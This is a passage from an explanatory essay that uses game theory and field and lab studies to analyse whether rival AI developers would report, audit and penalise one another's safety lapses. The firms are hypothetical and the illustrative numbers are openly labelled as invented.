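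What a firm loses by reporting matters more than the number of firms. With three firms, raising that loss from a fifth of the benefit to four-fifths raises the chance that no firm reports from 9 percent to 72 percent. An agreement that protected firms from retaliation and legal trouble would probably encourage reporting more than one that kept its membership small. Naming a reporter in advance would also help, because firms would not have to guess whether another will report. Diekmann found a definitive answer to what a rational player should do only in the version of the game where players can talk freely.

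People volunteer more than this theory predicts. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 and about 100. A volunteer secured 10 euros for everyone in the group but paid either 5 or 8 euros. In groups of three, somebody volunteered 67 percent of the time at the lower cost and 41 percent at the higher. All 16 of the larger groups had at least one volunteer, although the formula predicts that nobody would volunteer in about half of such groups at the lower cost and four-fifths at the higher. There were only two groups of 39 and two of about 100, but the 12 groups of 15 alone are hard to reconcile with the formula.

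The larger groups succeeded because people's willingness to volunteer fell little as group size increased. At the lower cost, 31 percent volunteered in groups of three and 21 percent in the group of 103. This was wasteful, since around 20 people in the largest group paid for something that one could have provided. For a serious fault in an AI model, though, receiving 20 reports is better than risking none.

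People seem to keep volunteering even with practice. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) also varied group size, and according to Kopányi-Peuker, its players repeated the game 20 times in groups of 2 to 12. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteer at all. Goeree and colleagues explain this by assuming some randomness in people's choices. If everyone has even a small chance of volunteering for reasons other than their expected payoff, a large group will usually contain somebody who does.

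It is unclear whether companies are random in this helpful way. A decision to accuse a competitor would pass through lawyers and senior managers, who might reach the same cautious conclusion at every firm. But a company has thousands of employees, and one of them may speak up when management would not.

A larger group may also contain a firm with unusually little to lose by reporting a rival. *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) studies players whose costs differ and who each know only their own. As the group grows, the chance of success can rise or fall, but the average member's expected welfare always rises. In a very large group, everyone can expect to do as well as a lone player with the lowest possible cost. Among AI developers, the firm with the lowest cost of reporting might be one that does no business with Alder and is already on bad terms with it.

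Each firm can also lose less by reporting when others report too, because Alder cannot easily retaliate against all of them. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (Amir, Machowska and Tian, 2025) models a loss that falls steeply with each extra volunteer. Suppose a lone reporter suffers a loss equal to 0.2 of the benefit, two reporters lose 0.04 each, and three lose 0.008 each. Under the paper's equations, the chance that no one reports is then about 0.2 percent with two firms and 0.1 percent with twelve, so the larger group is more likely to report. This result requires the loss to fall steeply. If volunteers only split a fixed loss equally, larger groups are still less likely to act.

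A competitor's complaint may carry little weight alone, because everyone knows the competitor has something to gain. If a regulator would act only when two or three developers complained, several firms would have to volunteer. Peña (2024) notes that the theoretical decline with group size also applies when more than one volunteer is needed.

### Who pays for the penalty?

Suppose Birch does report the fault and Alder ignores the report. Birch could penalise Alder by no longer sharing warnings about jailbreaks, but Alder would then stop sharing its own. Suppose losing Alder's warnings costs Birch $300,000, and the penalty makes Alder behave better in future, which is worth $200,000 to each firm in the group, including Birch. In a group of ten, the penalty produces a total benefit of $2 million at a cost of $300,000, but Birch loses $100,000 by imposing it, as would any other member.

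This is the second-order free-rider problem that Elster described in trade unions. Adding firms increases the penalty's value to the group without giving the firm that has to impose it any more reason to do so. If Alder's better behaviour were worth $400,000 to each firm instead, any one of them would gain by imposing the penalty alone, and the group would be back in the volunteer's dilemma, with each firm waiting for another to act.

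Alder can work out in advance that no rival will find a penalty worth imposing, so the threat of one has no effect. Carpenter (2006) points out in *Punishing free-riders* that, by this logic, costly punishment should deter no one, whatever the size of the group.

The easiest penalty to impose is to stop cooperating, and it works best between two firms. If Alder cheats on a two-firm agreement, Birch can end the agreement, and Alder loses the benefit of Birch's tests. In a group of twelve, Birch would also withdraw its tests from ten firms that had done nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* argues more generally that when many members of a large group free ride, the others cannot punish them by refusing to cooperate without harming themselves. The members could expel Alder instead, but then Alder would no longer be tested. Firms that expect to deal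 with one another for years have other ways to make a threat credible.

### What a rival gains by exposing a rival

If Birch publishes a serious fault in Alder's model, some of Alder's customers may move to Birch, and the extra revenue could pay for the testing many times over. Villagers who report a neighbour for illegal grazing don't usually gain customers by doing so.

But Alder's customers may also move to Cedar, which did nothing. Suppose exposing the fault costs Alder $12 million in sales, which its rivals split equally, and publishing costs a firm $1 million. Each rival gains $6 million if there are two of them, but only $1.1 million if there are eleven, barely more than the cost of publishing. With thirteen or more, each rival's share is less than that cost, so nobody publishes. Under the volunteer's dilemma formula, the chance that nobody publishes is 3 percent with two rivals, 33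 percent with five and 91 percent with eleven.

Reporting can therefore collapse when rivals have to divide a fixed reward. The decline was gentler in the earlier table because it assumed each firm gained as much in a large group as in a small one. Real firms would probably have both kinds of reason to report. If fewer accidents were also worth $5 million to each rival, however many there were, the chance that no rival reports would be about 1 percent with two rivals and 14 percent with eleven, and it would never exceed 20 percent.

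Some rewards go only to the firm that publishes. Birch might gain a reputation for rigour, or use the comparison in its advertising. If such a reward outweighs what it loses by publishing, Birch has reason to report the fault whatever the others do, and the number of firms hardly matters.

But a false accusation can earn the same reward. Suppose Birch gains $3 million if customers believe a charge against Alder and loses $10 million if they discover it was false. A dishonest Birch would accuse Alder whenever the risk of discovery was below 23 percent. Birch may not need to lie, since it can choose the tests on which Alder does worst or leave a grading error uncorrected. OpenAI, by contrast, disclosed its own grading errors in the 2025 exchange.

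Alder can also retaliate by publishing faults in Birch's next model. In a group of three, Birch would gain $6 million from exposing Alder but could then lose $12 million if Alder retaliated. In a group of twelve, Birch would gain only $1.1 million because more rivals would share the benefit, but it could still lose $12 million because it would bear the retaliation alone.

If both firms foresee this, they may go easy on each other without discussing it. They would report real but minor faults, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a mild report reflected this leniency, good models or politeness. For example, OpenAI may have been fair to Anthropic in 2025 out of either honesty or courtesy.

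This leniency is harder to sustain in a larger group, because every firm that knows about the fault has to stay silent. If each has a 5 percent chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent with two firms and 43 percent with eleven. Adding firms therefore makes it harder for them to agree, tacitly or otherwise, not to check each other, though it also weakens some of their reasons for checking.

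### Group size in the laboratory

Carpenter ran the most direct test of whether mutual monitoring weakens in larger groups. He put 735 students into groups of 5 or 10 for ten rounds, reshuffling the groups after every round so that nobody could build up a relationship. In each round, students had 20 tokens each to keep or pay into a common pot. Every token in the pot gave each member either 0.375 or 0.75 of a token, depending on the session. The students then learned what the others had paid and could spend their own money to punish them. The first penalty point cost one token and cut the target's earnings for that round by 10 percent, and each further point cost more than the last.

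Carpenter also varied how many people each student could watch and punish: everyone else in the group, half of them, one person, or nobody.

The students in groups of ten contributed no less than those in groups of five. When students could watch everyone or half their group, contributions in the groups of ten rose to nearly 100 percent by the last round, while those in the groups of five stayed roughly at their starting level. Punishment alone does not explain this, because contributions also did not fall with group size in the earlier experiments Carpenter reviews, which had groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 and no punishment.

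Students behaved a little like the firms in the volunteer's dilemma. After adjusting for the amount of free riding they saw, each spent about 2.5 fewer tokens on punishment in a group of ten than in a group of five, a large drop given the average of 2.8. But the larger groups contained more punishers, which largely offset the drop.

The design favoured larger groups because a free rider among nine full contributors earned more than one among four, so a 10 percent penalty took away more tokens. At the lower return from the pot, a one-token penalty reduced such a free rider's earnings by 5 tokens in a group of five and 8.75 in a group of ten. Comparing groups of five at the higher return with groups of ten at the lower return almost removes this advantage, since the reductions are then 8 and 8.75 tokens. The larger groups still did well in that comparison, so the stronger penalty probably doesn't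 explain the whole result.

The number of people watching each student mattered more than the size of the group. Watching half the group worked almost as well as watching all of it, but watching one person worked no better than having no punishment. This was partly because free riders responded strongly to penalties when several people could punish them, and much less when only one could. Carpenter suggests that people give way to a group but resist a single critic.

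This counts against assigning one tester to each developer in a large group, the arrangement that needs the fewest tests. If half of the other developers tested each one, a group of twelve would need about 66 sets of tests instead of 12. But Carpenter did not try any number between one watcher and half the group, so two or three testers for each developer might be enough.

The results also show that false accusations are harmful, because punishing an above-average contributor undid about as much as punishing a below-average one achieved. Each penalty point led a below-average contributor to give about 0.3 tokens more in the next round, while above-average contributors gave about 0.3 tokens less when students punished them.

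Students and companies may punish for different reasons. In a separate study of work teams, Carpenter and his co-authors attribute successful mutual monitoring to "strong reciprocity", the willingness of some people to punish shirkers at their own expense. They argue that the group need not be small. Still, some members must be willing to pay to act on their indignation, and a company's managers may find such spending hard to justify to shareholders. The students also saw one another's contributions on a screen that was always accurate, whereas an AI developer would spend most of its monitoring effort finding out whether a rival has been careless.

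### Group size in the forest

Field studies run longer and involve larger stakes. The most detailed comes from the Wolong Nature Reserve in Sichuan, China. From 2001 the reserve's administrators paid about 1,100 rural households to guard parcels of forest against illegal logging. They assigned the households to groups of 1 to 16, and households could not choose their group or parcel. Each group decided how often to patrol and whether to take turns.

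Yang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes*, surveyed 156 of these households and used satellite images to measure the change in forest cover on 151 parcels between 2001 and 2007. Households in middle-sized groups of eight or nine patrolled the most, about 9.2 days a year each. Forest cover increased most, by 15.8 percent, where nine households shared a parcel.

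Yang and colleagues attribute the peak to two opposing effects. Each additional household made a given household about 15 percentage points more likely to do no patrolling. It also made the group about 10 points more likely to have its own punishments for free riders, and groups with such punishments had much less free riding. A household in a larger group seems to have faced more pressure from neighbours whose good opinion it wanted to keep.

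These averages cannot explain the peak by themselves. Multiplied together, they imply that stricter enforcement cancelled only about a third of the extra free riding, so if both effects were the same at every group size, free riding would keep growing. The balance must shift somewhere around eight or nine households, which Yang and colleagues infer from the shape of the results. The peak itself seems fairly solid. In forest cover, it remains when they leave out either the parcels guarded by a single household or the two parcels with the largest groups.

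How much a household patrolled did not always indicate how well its parcel was protected. Households with strong ties to local leaders patrolled 54 percent less than others, apparently because their standing in the community kept loggers away. Similarly, a developer known for thorough testing might deter careless releases while running fewer tests than its rivals.

Arun Agrawal and Sanjeev Goyal found a similar pattern in 2001 among village forest councils in the Kumaon Himalaya of northern India. The villages paid guards to protect their forests, and middle-sized villages did this best. Small villages struggled to raise a guard's wage, a fixed cost that larger ones could spread across more households. The largest had trouble getting everyone to pay. Yang and colleagues object that earlier studies of this kind compared results with group size without ruling out other explanations. Paying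 guards is also closer to hiring an outside monitor than to peer monitoring.

Eight developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum or have signed the White House Accord. The findings from Wolong give little basis for concluding that the industry is about the right size. Yang and colleagues expect the best size to differ from place to place, and they think family ties and active officials helped produce the pattern they found.

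Officials gave the Wolong households reasons to watch each other. They inspected the parcels twice a year and cut the whole group's payment if they found illegal logging. They also paid cash to anyone who reported a lawbreaker, and waived the penalty for households that reported the logging themselves. Developers could imitate the last two rules, for instance by paying a firm for each confirmed fault it finds in a rival's model. But every group in Wolong worked under the same rules, so we can't tell from the study how much the rules contributed.

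A more basic difference is that each household added to a Wolong group helped watch the same forest, whereas each new developer brings its own models, which the others have to test. The benefit of extra monitors, which helped Wolong groups up to a size of eight or nine households, would therefore be weaker among developers unless the newcomer did more testing than it created for the others.

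## Can the prospect of future dealings keep many firms monitoring one another?

In theory, the prospect of future dealings can keep many firms monitoring one another, if they catch shirkers often enough and care enough about the future. Adding firms doesn't by itself make monitoring harder to sustain. It becomes harder when the amount of checking stays fixed as the number of firms grows, when news of a breach travels slowly, or when the only available penalty is to end the agreement for everyone. Most of these results come from economic models of traders or abstract players, and nobody has measured the quantities that would determine whether monitoring would last among AI developers.

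### When shirking doesn't pay

If Alder, Birch and Cedar tested one another's models only once, Alder would lose nothing by skimping on its tests, but if they expect to test every year, it risks losing its rivals' future cooperation. The three could agree to keep testing until they catch someone skimping, and then to stop for good.

Let g be what Alder gains by shirking for one period, p the chance that the others catch it, and v the value to Alder of each later period of cooperation. Alder counts a benefit in the next period as worth a fraction δ (delta) of the same benefit today, a benefit in the period after that as worth δ², and so on. All the cooperation still to come is then worth v(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which adds up to vδ/(1−δ). Shirking puts that sum at risk with probability p, so Alder keeps its promise if

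g ≤ p·v·δ/(1−δ)

With g = 1, v = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, future cooperation is worth 4.5 to Alder, so the detection probability p must be at least 1/4.5, or about 0.22. Rivals who catch only one breach in four can therefore still deter Alder from breaching. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which is partly about AI governance, derives the same condition for an agreement that ends at the first alarm.

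Meeting the condition only makes cooperation possible. No testing at all is still an equilibrium too, however patient the firms are.

### Checking that keeps pace with the group, and checking that doesn't

Suppose each new firm brings its own auditors, so that somebody still checks every firm once a period, and each audit catches a breach with probability 0.6. Then p is 0.6 whether there are three firms or thirty. Since this is well above 0.22, adding firms does no harm.

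Suppose the industry can carry out only three audits per period and assigns them at random. Each of n firms then has a 3/n chance of an audit, so p = 1.8/n. With eight firms, p is 0.225, which is just enough to deter shirking. With nine, p falls to 0.20 and every firm would rather shirk, even though the temptation is the same as before.

Eight is also the number of developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum or signed the White House Accord, but that is a coincidence. The limit moves a long way with small changes in how much firms care about the future:

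| Weight on the next period (δ) | Chance of detection needed | Largest group that three audits can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.22 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 0.11 | 17 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 89 |

More audits would also raise the limit. At δ = 0.9, a group of twelve needs five per period.

The calculation holds v fixed, but cooperation may be worth more in a larger group. Suppose each rival's cooperation is worth 0.25 per period to Alder, so that v is 0.5 with two rivals and 2.75 with eleven. In the group of twelve, three audits have only a 15 percent chance of catching Alder, but Alder has more to lose. The right-hand side of the condition is therefore 3.7, compared with 2.7 in the group of three, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. The assumption that each rival adds the same value fits the developers' exchange of warnings about jailbreaks, where each extra firm may notice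 something new, better than it fits the testing of Alder's own models, where the eleventh tester probably finds little that the first ten missed.

### How much a large group has to know

The three-audit example is an instance of a general result. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, study groups in which luck partly hides each member's conduct. Among AI developers, for example, whether a released model is faulty depends on luck as well as the developer's care.

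One alarm for the whole industry would be enough if only shirking could set it off, because every firm would know that its own breach would trigger it, however many other firms there were. If bad luck can also set it off, the alarm in a large group sounds most of the time because some firm is usually unlucky, and no single firm's behaviour makes much difference to whether it sounds.

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that cooperation is impossible when (1−δ)N/C is large, where δ is the players' patience, N is the number of players, and C measures how much the group learns each period about how individual members have acted. For a given level of patience, C therefore has to grow in proportion to N to keep cooperation possible. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) had already shown that players in large groups with noisy monitoring tend to behave as if they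 would never meet again. The newer result shows how much monitoring it would take to prevent that.

It also shows that random audits are almost as good as any other way of collecting the information, which is somewhat reassuring for an industry with few auditors. Such audits can sustain cooperation if (1−δ)N/C is small even when multiplied by the logarithm of N, which grows very slowly as N increases.

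Monitoring also depends on whether information covers the industry as a whole or each firm separately. A yearly count of AI accidents, or a poll of public trust in the industry, is a single figure, so the group learns no more about each firm from it when there are twelve firms than when there are three. If every developer has its own test report, the amount of information grows with the number of firms. Sugaya and Wolitzky similarly contrast a market price, which reflects everyone's conduct at once, with eBay's ratings of individual sellers.

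Only participants who could gain by cheating need to be monitored. In one example, a seller deals with many buyers and only the seller is tempted to cheat, so monitoring the seller is enough, however many buyers there are. If only a few AI developers stood to gain much by cutting corners on safety, the industry could concentrate its audits on them, provided it knew who they were.

### Ending the agreement or expelling one firm

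Sugaya and Wolitzky open with a passage from David Hume about two neighbours who agree to drain a meadow. Each can see that failing to do his part will lead to "the abandoning of the whole project". Hume thought a thousand people could never manage such an agreement.

Mistaken accusations make the threat to abandon the agreement less effective as the group grows. Suppose that in any period there is a 2 percent chance that the others wrongly conclude that a given firm has shirked, and that the first accusation ends the agreement. Even if every firm is honest, a mistake ends the agreement after about 17 periods on average with three firms, and after about five with twelve. Each firm in the larger group then has less to lose by shirking, because the agreement probably won't last long anyway.

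With g, v and δ as before, the other firms now need a 37 percent chance of catching a shirker in a group of three and an 84 percent chance in a group of twelve. In a group of fifteen, even certain detection would not be enough. If the group instead expels only the accused firm and carries on, it needs about a 28 percent chance of catching a shirker at any size, as long as cooperation with the remaining members is worth as much as before.

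The firms could be more forgiving and end the agreement only after several accusations in one period. The agreement would then last longer, but a single firm's breach would seldom determine whether it ended. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that every collective rule of this kind has the same problem. The players must be exponentially more patient as their number grows, so such rules can't work for any reasonably large group. Penalties aimed at the individual culprit work far better, even when the group has too little information to watch everyone closely.

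Large groups that do cooperate seem to use penalties aimed at individual members. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers organises more than 7,000 producers and monitors their sales. A producer who breaks the rules may face a search of the sugar shack, the loss of its syrup and a fine. Sugaya and Wolitzky doubt that fear of a price war does much to keep the others in line. But the federation has the government's backing, so it doesn't show that peers can manage without an authority. Sugaya and Wolitzky say that nobody has properly tested their prediction about individual and collective penalties. Carpenter's students, who could fine one another individually, did as well in groups of ten as in groups of five, which is consistent with their prediction.

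### Who hears about a breach

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone learns of a breach at the same time. *Cooperation with Network Monitoring* (Wolitzky, 2012) examines groups in which each player sees only some of the others. A player who sees someone shirk stops cooperating, the players watching that player then stop too, and the breakdown spreads. How strongly this deters the first player from shirking depends on how many others eventually stop cooperating and how soon.

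Twelve developers might be arranged in a circle, with each watching only its two neighbours. If one firm shirks, its neighbours know after one round of tests, but the firm opposite does not react until after the sixth round, which is three years if each round takes six months.

Wolitzky calculates how much effort such a circle can sustain when everyone benefits equally from everyone else's effort. At δ = 0.9, a circle of 11 can sustain the ideal effort. A circle of 31 can sustain 204 units per player, compared with an ideal of 225, and a circle of 101 can sustain 321, compared with an ideal of 2,500. Each player does more in the larger circles but falls much further short of the ideal. If every player could watch every other, they could sustain the ideal effort at any group size, as long as δ was at least 0.5. Adding a link between two players who could not previously see each other always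 helps.

The effect of group size depends on whether members have to divide the benefit among themselves. If they do, the share of the group that hears about a breach matters. That share usually shrinks as the group grows, so smaller groups tend to do better. Larger groups tend to do better when everyone enjoys the whole benefit, because the number who hear matters instead. AI safety probably involves both kinds of benefit, since everyone benefits from a prevented accident but rivals have to divide a disgraced firm's customers.

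Distance can similarly weaken the flow of news. Dixit (2003), in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, places traders around a circle, where distance may stand for geography or for social and economic differences. Traders meet their neighbours more often than distant strangers, but they gain more from trading with strangers. Each trades twice, with a different partner each time. Someone who cheats the first partner gets a worse deal from the second if the second has heard about it, which is less likely the farther apart the two partners are.

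In Dixit's model of traders arranged around a circle, everyone is honest with everyone if the world is small enough. Past a critical size, honest trade usually shrinks, even among the existing traders. Suppose a trader is barely deterred from cheating the person on the far side of the circle. When new people arrive there, a victim on one side of them may be too far away to warn the cheat's future partner on the other side. Cheating becomes safer, and traders who used to be just close enough to trust one another no longer are. A cheat also risks losing profitable deals with the newcomers, which discourages cheating, but in Dixit's calculations this effect is usually weaker.

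An outside enforcer could restore honesty everywhere, at a cost. The table puts invented numbers into the payoff formula from Dixit's lecture notes, *Economic Governance 2* (2007). It assumes that the critical size is 2, that enforcement costs 0.7, and that honest trade shrinks as shown once the world grows past the critical size.

| Distance to the farthest trader | Distance over which traders stay honest unaided | Payoff without an enforcer | Payoff with an enforcer |
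|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.24 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.46 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.11 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.79 | 1.29 |

Dixit writes in his abstract that "intermediate-size worlds fare worst." The traders do best at size 2, when they govern themselves. At sizes 3 and 4, they are worse off than in a smaller or much larger world, even if they choose the better arrangement at each size.

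This doesn't apply directly to a dozen AI developers, because the model depends on news failing to travel. A published report that Alder's AI helps people build weapons would reach every rival within hours. Developers would have more trouble discovering the breach than spreading news of it. Distance might still matter between countries, since an American firm may not believe a Chinese firm's accusation, or may never hear about a breach that a Chinese developer's domestic rivals have discovered.

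Dixit (2004), in *Two-Tier Market Institutions*, suggests using local monitors who share the names of cheats through a small upper body. If the cost of monitoring a trade rises in proportion to its distance from the monitor, doubling the size of the market quadruples a single monitor's total costs. Splitting the market between two local monitors halves the total, before counting the cost of the upper body. Diamond dealers have a similar arrangement. When a dealer refuses to pay an award made by one exchange's arbitrators, that exchange sends his name and photograph to the clubrooms of all the others. American and Chinese developers could each monitor their own group and exchange confirmed findings, though they would need more trust in each other's verdicts than they have shown so far.

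### A central record with no power to punish

A central body can also help with peer monitoring, even if it has far less power than an authority would. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) describes such a body in a model inspired by medieval merchants. In the model, no two merchants meet more than once and none can learn without help how a new partner has treated others, so without some institution they all cheat.

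The model then adds a judge who keeps a list of unpaid judgments but has no other means of enforcement. Before a deal, a merchant pays the judge a fee to ask whether the other party is on the list, and refuses to deal honestly with anyone who is. A merchant who is cheated can complain, also at some expense, but only if he paid for the enquiry beforehand. The judge then awards damages, which the cheat can refuse to pay. If he refuses, his name goes on the list and other merchants will no longer deal honestly with him.

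The rules give each merchant a private reason to do what the group needs. He makes the enquiry because he could not complain without it, and complains because he expects to collect damages. A merchant who cheats pays them because future business is worth more to him than the damages. The damages must therefore be large enough to deter cheating and make a complaint worthwhile, but small enough that the cheat would rather pay than leave the trade.

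These conditions can hold even when the temptation to cheat is strong. In one of the paper's examples, an honest deal earns 1 and cheating earns 7. An enquiry costs a third of the honest profit, a complaint costs 3, and the victim receives only half of any damages paid. Honest dealing is still sustainable if δ is at least 0.9.

The judge might be corrupt. Milgrom and colleagues show that he can have good reason not to extort money from honest merchants, because they would refuse to pay and would stop buying his services. Milgrom and colleagues think it is harder to stop him from taking bribes from people who want to stay off the list.

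The historical account is doubtful. Milgrom and colleagues were partly inspired by the Champagne trade fairs, but *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) finds that public courts enforced contracts there. By the 1260s the wardens of the fairs could fine merchants, confiscate their goods and imprison them. The model's logic still holds, but the fairs are not evidence that record-keeping works in practice without enforcement power.

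A similar record for AI could list serious faults that a neutral reviewer has confirmed and the developer has not fixed. The Frontier Model Forum might keep the record without inspecting anyone, so it would not become a central monitor. But developers don't depend on trade with one another, so Alder could survive its rivals' disapproval. The record would put more pressure on developers if business customers and government buyers checked it before signing contracts. Relying on buyers might also avoid some of the antitrust risk of developers jointly refusing to deal with a competitor.

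Who decides what goes on the list would matter a great deal. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) studies players who choose which parts of their own past to disclose, and finds that those who expect to be around for long enough almost never cooperate. A record of what developers choose to disclose about themselves could have the same weakness. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) is more encouraging. It models firms exchanging information about computer security, and finds that sufficiently patient firms can sustain nearly full disclosure if a monitor publishes even an imperfect verdict on each of them.

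### How well do AI developers fit?

According to the press release for the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics, cooperation is harder when there are many participants, when they interact rarely, when their relations may break off or the time horizon is short, and when they can't clearly see what the others are doing. There are few AI developers, but the other conditions are less favorable to cooperation among them. Anthropic and OpenAI have completed one exchange of tests, and their attempt to arrange another fell through, so neither has had much ongoing cooperation to lose.

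The arrangement's biggest weakness may be that it could end. The weight δ reflects both ordinary impatience and the chance that there will be no next period. Suppose Alder discounts next year's benefits by 5 percent and sees a 20 percent chance that a merger, a new law or one firm's runaway lead will end the arrangement within the year. Then δ is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, and with g and v as before, the others must catch 63 percent of breaches. If audits catch only 60 percent, auditing every firm every year would not be enough. A known end date would be worse. No firm would have a reason to comply in the final round, so none could lose anything by breaching the agreement in the round before it, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round.

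The temptation could also grow. If a few months of cutting corners could win a lasting lead, g might be 5 instead of 1, and since future cooperation is worth only 4.5 in the example, even certain detection would not deter Alder. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues similarly that the most stable agreement between rival states is the one that least improves the first defector's chance of winning the race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development between two powers, in which growing computing power lets a secret project catch up with the frozen frontier ever faster. In the model, halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation possible until about the 32nd month, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. Both works deal with two states restraining development, so they apply only indirectly to a dozen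 firms testing one another's models.

Developers would have to detect two kinds of breach. Alder might be careless with its own model, or it might run only a cursory test on Birch's. The cursory test is probably harder to notice, since a clean report may just mean that Birch's model is safe, but Birch could check by hiding a known fault in the copy it gives Alder. Nobody has published an estimate of how often one developer would catch either breach by another, so the 0.6 used above is only a placeholder.

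The possible penalties also have drawbacks. Ending all testing would hurt Birch, Cedar and the public as well as Alder, so the firms would soon have reason to start again. If Alder expects them to, the threat will deter it much less. Shutting only Alder out of the exchange of warnings is the kind of individual penalty that works in large groups, but it would leave people using Alder's models more exposed to the next jailbreak. A penalty that cost Alder sales would do less damage to safety, but it would work only if customers heard about the breach and cared enough to leave.

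## Does one developer's safety effort encourage or replace another's?

One developer's safety effort can either encourage or replace another's. Precautions against an accident that would hurt the whole industry tend to encourage similar precautions elsewhere, while safety research that everyone can copy tends to replace other firms' research. This theory comes from economics, and the numbers in the worked examples are invented. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published safety policies under which they may raise or lower their standards in line with their rivals', but nobody has measured how developers respond to one another.

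### Complements and substitutes, defined

Let u be Alder's payoff, x its safety effort and y Birch's. The marginal return to Alder's effort, ∂u/∂x, is what Alder gains from doing a little more. Efforts are strategic complements if this return rises with Birch's effort (∂²u/∂x∂y > 0) and strategic substitutes if it falls (∂²u/∂x∂y < 0). If the return does not depend on y, Birch's effort gives Alder no reason to change its own.

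The earlier examples of shared testing included two of these cases. Birch's testing didn't affect the value of Alder's next day of testing when the benefit was steady, but their efforts were substitutes when the benefit levelled off.

Alder may benefit from Birch's effort in all three cases. The sign shows only whether Birch's effort makes Alder want to do more or less. Substitution is not always bad for safety. If Cedar stops looking for a fix because Birch has published one, Cedar's customers are no worse off.

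### The weakest effort, the total or the best

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that it can instead equal the smallest contribution, under a weakest-link rule, or the largest, under a best-shot rule.

If Alder, Birch and Cedar put in 6, 4 and 2 units of effort, the three rules give very different results:

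| Rule | Level of safety | Gain if Alder adds a unit | Gain if Cedar adds a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Best shot | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Protecting dangerous models from theft is close to a weakest-link problem. If all three firms have a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a thief needs only one copy and will probably target the least secure firm. Blomquist and colleagues make a similar comparison with disease control, where an outbreak in one poorly monitored place can spread everywhere.

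A published safety method is closer to a best shot, because one firm's breakthrough could serve all the others. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a system will behave as intended. Their example of efforts that add up is jointly developing standards for assessing safety. Searches for jailbreaks also add up, as long as the firms look in different places.

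Weakest-link efforts are complements. Alder gains nothing by making its security better than Cedar's, but if Cedar improves, Alder may gain by keeping up. Best-shot efforts are substitutes, because once Birch has published a good method, a slightly worse one adds nothing. Each firm may then wait for another to do the work, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Efforts that add up are independent if each extra unit of effort brings the same benefit, and substitutes if the extra benefit shrinks as the total effort grows.

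Firms find it harder to match each other's safety efforts in a large group, even when all of them want to. Imagine that better security costs each firm $6 million and is worth $10 million to each, but only if every firm adopts it. One firm, Alder, thinks each rival is 95 percent likely to adopt it. With two rivals, there is a 90 percent chance that both will, so the expected benefit is $9 million and Alder goes ahead. With eleven rivals, each still 95 percent likely to adopt it, the chance that all of them will is only 57 percent. The expected benefit is then $5.7 million, which is less than the cost, so Alder doesn't go ahead.

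Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules in the laboratory. As theory predicts, people free rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. The players moved in turn, which probably made it easier for them to match a partner than it would be for firms that have to guess what their rivals are doing.

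### When one careless firm can ruin the others

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. It was in a bag from Malta that was transferred at Frankfurt and again at London's Heathrow, and nobody inspected it at either airport. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) discusses this case and examines whether an airline would pay to screen its passengers' luggage when a bomb could still arrive from an airline that doesn't.

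Kunreuther and Heal also analyse computer networks, where one infected machine can infect all the rest. This version is closer to the fear that one AI accident would lead to a harsh law for every developer. Suppose care costs Alder 7. Without it, Alder has a 0.1 chance of an accident that costs it 100. Each careless rival independently has the same chance of an accident that also costs Alder 100. The first accident ruins Alder, so a second does it no further harm.

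Taken alone, care is worth 10 to Alder, because it removes a 0.1 chance of losing 100. But it is worth nothing if a rival's accident ruins Alder anyway. With k careless rivals, the chance that none of them has an accident is 0.9^k. Care therefore pays if

10 · 0.9^k > 7

The left-hand side is 10 when every rival is careful, and falls to 9, 8.1, 7.29 and 6.56 with one, two, three and four careless rivals. Care is worthwhile with three careless rivals but not with four, so in a group of up to four firms, each is careful whatever the others do. With five or more firms, there are two equilibria. Every firm is careful in one, because care is then worth 10 to each of them, and no firm is careful in the other, because care is then worth less than 7.

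| Firms | Value of care if no rival takes any | Expected loss per firm if all are careless | Firms that must commit to bring the rest along |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.3 | 34 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 41 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 65 | 6 |
| 12 | 3.1 | 72 | 8 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 88 | 16 |

If all firms are careful, each pays 7 and loses nothing else. Ten careless firms expect to lose 65 each, yet none of them would gain by becoming careful alone, because it would pay 7 to reduce its expected loss by 3.9.

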